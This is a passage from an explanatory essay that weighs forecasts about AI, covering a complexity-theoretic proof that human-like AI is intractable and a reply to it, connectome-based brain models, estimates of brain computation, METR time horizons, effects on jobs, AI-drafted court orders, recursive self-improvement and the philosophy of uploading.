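They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which fixes how likely each pair is. Describing a situation takes at most *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation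 *s*. Her computer has room for a program of at most *K* digits.

Her task, which van Rooij and her co-authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* within that limit such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so, and *ε*(*n*) is the amount by which the program has to beat guessing. This amount may be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed number *d*. Suppose that two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2. Guessing then succeeds 25 percent of the time, and a program that succeeds 25.01 percent of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program when she tries only has to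 meet the same kind of minimum.

A problem is formally tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. At *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues reduce another problem to it, meaning they show that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also give a fast solution to the other problem.

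The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of *n* digits, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it has no fast general solution unless a widely held but unproved assumption in computer science is false. The proof then goes as follows:

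1. Suppose that a fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give *M* the strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Run *M* many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
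5. So *M* would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none.
6. So no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They add that engineers can't avoid the result by modelling language, perception and reasoning separately, because combining the models would then be intractable.

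### Guerzhoy's reply and what came later

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails at its second step. A method that learns human behaviour has to work only on the distribution of human behaviour. But the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance may come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and nobody has shown that *M* would work on those. Van Rooij and her co-authors use *D* for human behaviour when they describe the problem, but for an arbitrary distribution when they prove the theorem.

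Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no one can feasibly teach a computer to classify those photographs, but researchers taught one to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out teaching a computer to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

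Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English rarely produce random letters. A learning method can also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs partly because their design suits the structure of images. The theorem shows that no method learns every distribution quickly, but some method may still learn human behaviour quickly.

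Someone might defend the proof by saying that people can follow almost any procedure, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, a patient person with pencil and paper could compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn the pattern from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the data would probably include the person's intermediate steps, which could make the pattern easier to learn, and that program code for such procedures already exists. Deliberately leaving out the intermediate steps would make the task impossible, but also uninteresting.

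This reply defeats the proof as van Rooij and her co-authors present it. It also undermines their claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than any real engineer's, because she must cope with an arbitrary distribution, which makes her task much harder. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite. Learning from human data may still be intractable for some undiscovered reason, and useful inductive biases may not exist or may never be found.

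There is some evidence against the theorem's practical conclusion too. Its standard for success is only slightly better than guessing, and Centaur exceeded that when predicting the choices of people whose data it wasn't trained on. Van Rooij and her co-authors would answer that choosing between slot machines is a simple situation, and that performance will collapse as situations get more complex. But they don't say how complex a situation has to be for this to happen, which makes the prediction difficult to test.

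A later paper, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), reaches a related conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible environment, all learning methods do equally well, so a method that is good at some tasks must be bad at others. So no system can be a general learner regardless of the tasks it faces. Once someone specifies the tasks, the problem is well defined, but a solution is no longer universal. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine that can learn anything, but it doesn't prevent a machine from learning what people learn, since people aren't universal learners either.

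Universal approximation theorems show, roughly, that a large enough neural network can come as close as we like to any continuous function. They guarantee that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that anyone could afford the training. Landgrebe and Smith say their critics appeal to these theorems, and they are right to reject that reply for the purpose of forecasting.

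Even if a version of the proof were sound, behaving like a person would not be the same as doing useful work. For example, a program that never made multiplication mistakes like Ben's would be a better calculator but less like a person.

### How far copying a brain has got

The theorem concerns learning from examples of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to copying the brain's structure. Chalmers's emulation argument relies on such copying, which so far has produced detailed maps of small brains and rough models of what they do.

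In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of the 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in an adult female fruit fly's brain. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the brain towards the muscles.

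The closest thing to a working emulation based on these maps is the model Shiu and colleagues described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They simulated more than 125,000 neurons using the wiring and a prediction of which chemical messenger each neuron releases. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions. It also gave useful results for the circuit that controls antenna grooming.

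All the model's neurons follow the same simple electrical rule and stay silent until something excites them, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. The model has no hormones, direct electrical connections between neurons, hunger or learning. It reproduces how a taste leads to a movement, but not how a fly looks for food, eats until it is full and remembers where the food was.

A wiring map alone has never been enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Biologists published one in 1986 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but decades later models still captured only parts of the worm's behaviour. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection works at a given moment or how chemicals such as nitric oxide change it.

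Researchers have mapped only a small part of the mouse brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS consortium, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of tissue containing more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what cells did with how they were connected. In related work, a neural network that learned from such recordings predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. That network doesn't copy the wiring, so it is more like Centaur than like an emulation.

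A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many as the female fly brain mapped in 2024. The fly model gives Chalmers's argument some support, because a crude copy reproduced some real behaviour. But nobody knows how much of the detail missing from the fly model a copy of a human brain would need, which is why Chandaria and colleagues list tractability as a separate condition.

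### How much computing a brain does

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He tried to estimate the computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, rather than to copy one in detail.

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain partly by counting signals. Between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs between one and 100 basic arithmetical operations to reproduce each signal's effect, matching the brain takes between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He compared this range with estimates based on artificial vision systems, the physical limits on energy use and the brain's capacity for communication. He thought it more likely than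 not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 percent.

Those two figures differ by a factor of a million. If affordable computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 40 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. The range is so wide partly because biologists disagree about which processes in a neuron matter for the tasks a brain performs. If those tasks depend heavily on the slow chemistry that Cao describes, 100 operations per signal may be far too few.

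Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that someone already has the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, but an engineer who owns one still has to work out what to run on it. Chalmers made the same point in 2010, when he called software the main bottleneck and warned against forecasts that simply extend hardware trends.

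### Forecasts from measured performance

Another way to forecast is to measure what machines can already do and extend the trend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take on them. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

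Going from 320 minutes to a 40-hour working week is a 7.5-fold increase, or just under three doublings. That would take about eight and a half months at the faster rate and about 19 months at the slower one. This forecast does not depend on any view about neurons, algorithms or souls. METR scores a model on whether it completed the task, so a dualist who believes machines can never think could make the same forecast as Harari.

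This kind of forecast also has weaknesses. A model that completes only half of all five-hour tasks may fail too often for an employer. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, which a lawyer's or a manager's work often lacks. The measurements also depend on statistical choices. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

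METR's trend also comes with no explanation of why it should continue. Chalmers at least gives a reason to expect rapid progress, which is that better systems will design better successors. Anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that whatever produced the past gains, including investment and new training methods, will keep producing them.

By May 2026 the test was also nearly too easy for the best models. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, its score doesn't show how much longer the tasks could get before it failed. Until METR has enough longer tasks, forecasters who predict that machines will soon do a month's work unaided can't check whether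 the models are still following the trend.

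## From capable machines to changed jobs, law and religion

Capable machines change a society only if people use them, and people can have good reasons to adopt them slowly or not at all. Harari's forecasts about jobs are now old enough to compare with what has happened. He made his Davos forecasts about law and religion only in January 2026, but courts and churches have already had to respond to machines that write.

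### What Frey and Osborne estimated

Harari took his figures for jobs at risk from Frey and Osborne, who had asked a narrower question than he suggests. They and a group of AI researchers judged, for 70 occupations, whether a computer could do all the work if it had enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion or manual dexterity it requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations that scored above 70 percent employed 47 percent of US workers.

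These are probabilities that a job could be automated at some unspecified time, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Harari turned their 99 percent figure for telemarketers into a 99 percent chance that telemarketers will lose their jobs by 2033, which is a claim about what employers will do.

Two occupations on his list fared very differently in the first ten years. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of telemarketers fell by more than half between 2013 and 2023. The number of cashiers stayed at about 3.3 million, although their score was 97 percent and many shops had self-service checkouts. These shops still need staff to check ages, help confused customers and watch for theft. Algorithms may not explain the fall in telemarketing, since call blocking and online advertising also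 made cold calls less profitable.

### Driverless trucks

Harari wrote in 2017 that Google and Tesla were already making driverless trucks happen. Aurora, a Pittsburgh developer of automated driving systems, put its first driverless trucks into service in April 2025. Six months later it had five trucks making regular deliveries, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). They still carried an observer at a partner company's request, and Aurora was planning for when it could haul freight without one.

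By October 2026, Aurora had reported more than 500,000 driverless miles and planned to expand its fleet from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year (Financial Express, *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*). A long-haul driver may cover 100,000 miles a year, so the fleet's total equaled about five years of one driver's work. Aurora's third-quarter revenue was $3 million and its loss was $234 million (RTTNews, *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens*, 2026).

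Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks on US highways by 2030. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living, so that would be 1.5 trucks for every 100 drivers. A truck that needs no rest breaks might do the work of two or three people, so the fleet could replace 3 to 4.5 percent of drivers. This would be a large change for freight companies, but most truck drivers would still have jobs.

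Some of the obstacles have been technical. Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, and that newer software can cope with rain, fog and heavy wind. Another obstacle was a federal rule requiring drivers to place warning triangles around a truck stopped on the shoulder of a highway, which a driverless truck cannot do however well it drives. In 2026, regulators allowed such trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that they did this despite strong opposition from truck safety groups and an association of independent drivers.

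Harari was right that machines would drive trucks, and Levy and Murnane were wrong if their "foreseeable future" included the next 21 years. But nine years after Harari's excerpt appeared, the effect on drivers' jobs is still tiny.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Using AI in office work requires no new vehicles and often no regulator's permission, so AI might affect that work sooner. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) looked for such effects in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

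They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

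Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and made it more expensive for firms to expand (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also report facts that weaken their case. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe the gap without claiming to have shown that AI caused it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

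Even if AI caused the whole gap, the people affected are younger than those Harari worried about, such as the 40-year-old cashier or insurance agent who can't retrain. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable shortfall. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job in programming is still employable, since young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew. The longer-term danger is that a profession that stops hiring beginners will run short of experienced people.

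*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Yet other surveys suggest that nearly half of US workers had started using AI, so many people can use a tool before it changes much about their firm.

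### More code but little more software

Programming is a good place to see why, because software developers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

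The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, which are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before the changes become part of a project.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
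| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by saying that people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, take a simplified process with a single stage and equal weights, where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is human work on it, and *Y* is finished software:

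*Y* = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Code, human work and finished software all start at 1. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, finished software increases by 21 percent. If AI multiplies the code by a million, finished software increases by only 26 percent, because reviewers can't keep up.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

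The limit on human work is not permanent. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that firms still organise programming as they did before AI. They could use smaller teams, move people to the later stages, or let AI handle some of the approvals. If AI could also do the reviewing, and firms trusted it to, *H* would rise along with *C* and the 26 percent limit would no longer apply. At present, agents that work alone can't release software directly, because their designers left that step to people.

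### Writing a judgment and giving one

A law clerk who drafts a judgment is in a similar position to such an agent. The clerk may write every word, but the text, like a draft law, has no force until someone with authority issues it. Recent court cases test Harari's Davos argument on this point.

In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew court orders that contained serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, they explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools in drafting the orders, which had gone out without the usual checks. The orders had legal force until the judges withdrew them, because that force came from the judges' office, and better writing would not have added to it.

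The same episode suggests how Harari could turn out to be right. If a judge signed whatever the software drafted, the software would in effect decide the cases. Better drafts would make this more likely, because a judge who rarely finds mistakes has less reason to keep looking for them. So "AI will take over the legal system" follows from "AI writes better" only if we also assume that judges will stop checking or that legislatures will let them.

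Courts have so far insisted that people remain responsible. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had relied on precedents that didn't exist. In one, 18 of the 45 precedents cited were invented. The judges held the lawyers responsible for what they had filed and warned that submitting false material could be contempt of court.

Legislatures can also give authority to a machine that can't write at all. A speed camera can start a process that ends in a fine, because the law accepts its reading as evidence. Parliament could let a computer settle small parking disputes. It would need to be persuaded that the results were fair and cheap, but not that the computer could write well.

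The source of religious authority varies between religions. Anyone can learn the words a Catholic priest uses to absolve a penitent, but according to the Church they have no effect unless the speaker has been ordained. An AI that knew every book of theology would therefore still be unable to absolve anyone. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican offices issued in January 2025, says that human beings are truly moral agents and machines are not. In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome not to use AI to write their homilies, presumably because some had been tempted to.

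Harari's forecast is more plausible where authority depends on whom believers choose to consult. If members of a congregation ask a chatbot about scripture all week and hear their pastor only on Sunday, the pastor loses influence even though he keeps his job. According to Digital Watch, Harari also asked whether countries would extend freedom of religion to a sect that AIs had founded. A new sect would have no established clergy who could refuse to ordain an AI, so its success would depend mainly on whether people joined. He remarked that bots have functioned as persons on social media for at least a decade, and no law had to recognise them first.

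### Slow institutions and fast machines

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. The speed of adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits, workplaces and rules. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until owners redesigned the buildings around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators will want proof of safety.

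The warning triangles and the backlog of code reviews fit this account well. The hiring of young workers fits less well, since a 19 percent gap opened in under four years. Employers can leave a vacancy unfilled without redesigning anything or getting a regulator's approval.

The main argument for faster change is that AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude has gone from helping with short pieces of code to writing entire files, and says that AI able to build its own successors would be a major development in the history of technology. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Their condition is

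*r* × *e* × *c* > 1,

where *r* is how strongly research effort improves the algorithms, *e* is how strongly more capable AI increases research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms increase capability. They measure capability in points on an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests.

They estimate *r* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *e* has to be more than about 0.15. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, AI systems gain about 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15 percent more productive, that gain makes research about 1 percent more productive, which in time makes the algorithms another 1 percent more efficient. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the acceleration fades unless people supply more researchers or chips.

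Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time varied, and the calculation treats the gain as zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which over 16 points is a gain of about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over the same period, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

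This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but weaker evidence against one in the next few years. The effect of each point seems to be growing, and the calculation rests on several uncertain estimates. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a system could pass the threshold where improvements amplify themselves before anyone sees progress speed up. Steady progress today is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

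An acceleration in AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones most work requires. Machines might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at running a school. Cunningham and colleagues also write that "automatability does not imply automation", because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. Local opposition can also slow the building of data centres, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

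Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that capability might accelerate rapidly and still expect slow change in hospitals and courts, where someone has to approve each new use. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that laws and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration. Where companies can act without permission, as they could when bots spread on social media, change happens before a slow legislature has made any rules for it.

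## Which predictions depend on the mind being an algorithm

The evidence about truck drivers, young programmers and court orders came from payrolls, company reports and judges' letters, and nobody needed a theory of the mind to collect it. A forecast that a computer will take over a firm's invoicing doesn't depend on such a theory either. But someone who plans to live on as a computer program after death has to be right about what a mind is.

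### Losing one argument for a prediction

Even if people aren't algorithms, computers could still transform the world for some other reason, just as a street can be wet without rain. Concluding that computers won't transform the world because people aren't algorithms is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent.

A more modest criticism is that Harari's predictions lose their support if the algorithmic view is false, which may be all Mind Matters means by putting them on "thin ice". That would be right if the algorithmic view were the only reason to believe them. But forecasts about jobs have another source of support, because people can measure what machines do, what they cost and whom employers hire. A critic of such a forecast has to find fault with the measurements, or with the step from them to the forecast.

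Some philosophical arguments for the possibility of capable machines, such as Chalmers's emulation argument, also don't rely on the algorithmic view. The blogger Masley gives a simpler version in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. Masley starts from physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, and infers that the brain is a machine in a broad sense, so a machine that can do everything a brain does is possible in principle. This conclusion is modest, since the brain is already an example. Masley adds that the brain need not be a computer, and that such a machine could be built anytime from tomorrow to thousands of years from now.

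### What each prediction requires

In this table, "thought" means having beliefs and understanding, and "experience" means phenomenal consciousness.

| Prediction | What the machine must have | Version of functionalism it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computers take over many jobs | Capability | None |
| Computers speed up science | Capability | None |
| AI does most legal work, or decides cases | Capability, plus authority if it decides cases | None |
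| Some computers are conscious | Experience | Computational functionalism about experience, if running the program is what makes them conscious |
| People survive by mind uploading | Thought and experience, and they must belong to the same person | Computational functionalism about the whole mind, plus a suitable view of personal identity |
| AI serves as a friend or priest | Capability, if people only have to accept it; thought and experience, if it has to care about them | None for acceptance, computational functionalism for care |

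Predictions marked "None" in the table could come true even if every form of functionalism were false. Law is slightly different, because a parliament might refuse to let anything without a conscience sentence a defendant. The prediction about law would then depend on whether members of parliament believe machines have a conscience, and they could be wrong.

A philosopher can expect conscious computers without being a functionalist. On Chalmers's view, laws of nature might link experience to the right organisation, and Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. Versions of functionalism differ on which computers could be conscious. A language model that talks sensibly about being in pain might satisfy common-sense functionalism, but probably not psychofunctionalism, which requires the same psychological processes as ours. A detailed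 working copy of a human brain could satisfy both.

Mind uploading is supposed to produce such a copy. In the procedure Schneider and Mandik (2018) describe in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, a scanner records a brain so precisely that a software model of it thinks and behaves just as the original did. The scan probably destroys the original brain. The patient survives only if the computer has a mind and that mind is the patient's.

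A computer could run a copy of someone's mind without the copy being that person. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's brain and leaves her unharmed. The computer may now be running a mind with all her memories, but she is still alive outside it, and few people would say that she is also in the computer. If the program isn't her while she is alive, it is hard to see how destroying her brain would turn it into her. Someone can therefore accept that minds are algorithms and still think that a person whose brain is destroyed during uploading dies. Others reply that the continuation of a person's memories and character is what matters, and that a person could continue in two places.

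The last row of the table covers two predictions. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) reports growing evidence that people form social bonds with language models even when they know that these systems have no inner life. If a widower talks to a chatbot every evening and feels less lonely, the prediction that people will use AI as a friend has come true for him, but he is relying on a theory of the mind if he believes that the chatbot misses him when he is out.

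### How far a forecast moves

A prediction can also depend on a premise to a greater or lesser degree. One way to measure this is to ask how much its probability would change if someone changed their mind about the premise. Let *p* be a person's degree of belief that human minds are algorithms, *a* the probability they give a prediction if that premise is true, and *b* the probability they give it if the premise is false. Their overall forecast is

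*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe a forecaster who starts out fairly sure of the premise and then comes to doubt it.

| Prediction | If the premise is true | If it is false | Forecast when *p* = 0.9 | Forecast when *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers take over many jobs | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.455 |
| People survive by uploading | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.271 | 0.039 |

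The change in a forecast equals the gap between *a* and *b* multiplied by the change in *p*. When this person loses faith in the premise, *p* falls by 0.8. Their forecast about jobs therefore falls by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or four percentage points. Their forecast about uploading falls by 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.232, to about a seventh of what it was.

In these invented figures, the forecaster gives uploading a probability of only 0.30 even if minds are algorithms, because nobody may ever build a good enough scanner and the copy may not be the same person. They give it 0.01 rather than zero if minds are not algorithms, because experience might still accompany the right organisation for some other reason. The premise makes the prediction about jobs slightly more likely, because if minds are algorithms, copying what people do is at least a possible route to capable machines when other methods fail.

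This measure differs from how likely a prediction is. The forecast about jobs is close to 50% whether or not the mind is an algorithm, so this person is very unsure about it, but debating the nature of minds would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

### The best case that jobs depend on the premise too

A critic should dispute the figure of 0.45. People are the only systems known to have the full range of human abilities, and they may have those abilities because they are living and conscious. Knowing what fear feels like may be how a negotiator notices that the other side is frightened. A nurse may see which of ten patients needs her first because she cares what happens to them. Dreyfus and Jaeger argued along these lines, and Bishop and Nasuto suggested that consciousness might have effects that no computation could reproduce. If they are right, programs will take over the routine parts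 of such jobs and fail at the rest, and anyone who gives up the premise should lower the forecast a lot. The "None" in the table of requirements doesn't rule this out, because a prediction that could come true without functionalism might still be unlikely without it.

If human minds are not algorithms, how much to lower the forecast depends on why they are not. The reason might be that human ability depends on something algorithms lack. But if the only reason is that experience needs living tissue, as Seth suspects, machines could still have human abilities.

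More invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster who rejects the premise gives a 10 percent chance that ability depends on something algorithms lack. They put widespread automation at 0.09 if it does and at 0.49 if it doesn't. Their figure for jobs is then

0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.45,

which is the figure in the table. If they raise the 10 percent to 50 percent, the result is 0.29. Reducing belief in the premise from 0.9 to 0.1 would then move the overall forecast from 0.479 to 0.311, a drop of almost 17 points instead of four.

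So the gap for jobs can be large only for someone who thinks it fairly likely that useful abilities depend on something no algorithm has. Arguments that a computer can't feel pain, or that Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese, give little reason to think this. What machines have done is better evidence, because a task that an ordinary computer does well can't require anything non-algorithmic. In 1950, nobody had seen a computer translate a letter or write a program, and the theory that minds are algorithms was one of the main reasons to expect that one ever would. Computers now do both, so predictions about what they will be able to do depend less on the theory.

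We can infer much less from those successes about the tasks that machines still do badly. If some part of human work requires a living mind, it will be among the tasks left after machines take over the others. The premise that the mind is an algorithm therefore matters more to the forecast that computers will do every job than to the forecast that they will do many.

### What experts on digital minds expect

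Whether people's expectations follow their view of the mind is a question for psychology. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median participant put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the most common answer was 100 percent. The median probability was 73 percent that anyone will ever create one, and 50 percent that someone will do so by 2050.

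Some of the participants' written reasons were about the nature of mind. Many of those who thought digital minds possible pointed to a link between experience and functional organisation, and some used the neuron replacement argument. The reasons against included the claims that computational functionalism is probably false and that experience may need a biological material. Other reasons had nothing to do with what a mind is. When participants explained their dates, they most often mentioned the obstacle of a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from creating digital minds.

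The 90 percent figure does not represent experts in general. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and they say the sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. The median estimated chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5 percent among researchers on digital minds, 35 percent among philosophers and other academic specialists, and 15 percent among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so their figure is not reliable, but a different mix of participants could clearly have produced a different overall result.

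Another survey question compared digital minds with AGI, which Caviola and Saad defined only by capability, as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so few seem to think machines must have experiences before they can do most paid work. Some may expect the two to arrive together, and Caviola and Saad warn that the answers may partly reflect confidence that AGI is coming soon.

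Participants also thought that brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. These judgments make sense together if a brain simulation would satisfy even strict versions of functionalism but is harder to build than a machine learning system.

### What philosophers think about uploading

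Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a much larger survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, conducted in the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Each percentage below is the share who accepted or leaned towards an answer, out of those who gave an opinion on that question.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3% |
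| Does Searle's Chinese room understand? | No 67.1%, yes 17.8% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces their brain? | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5% |

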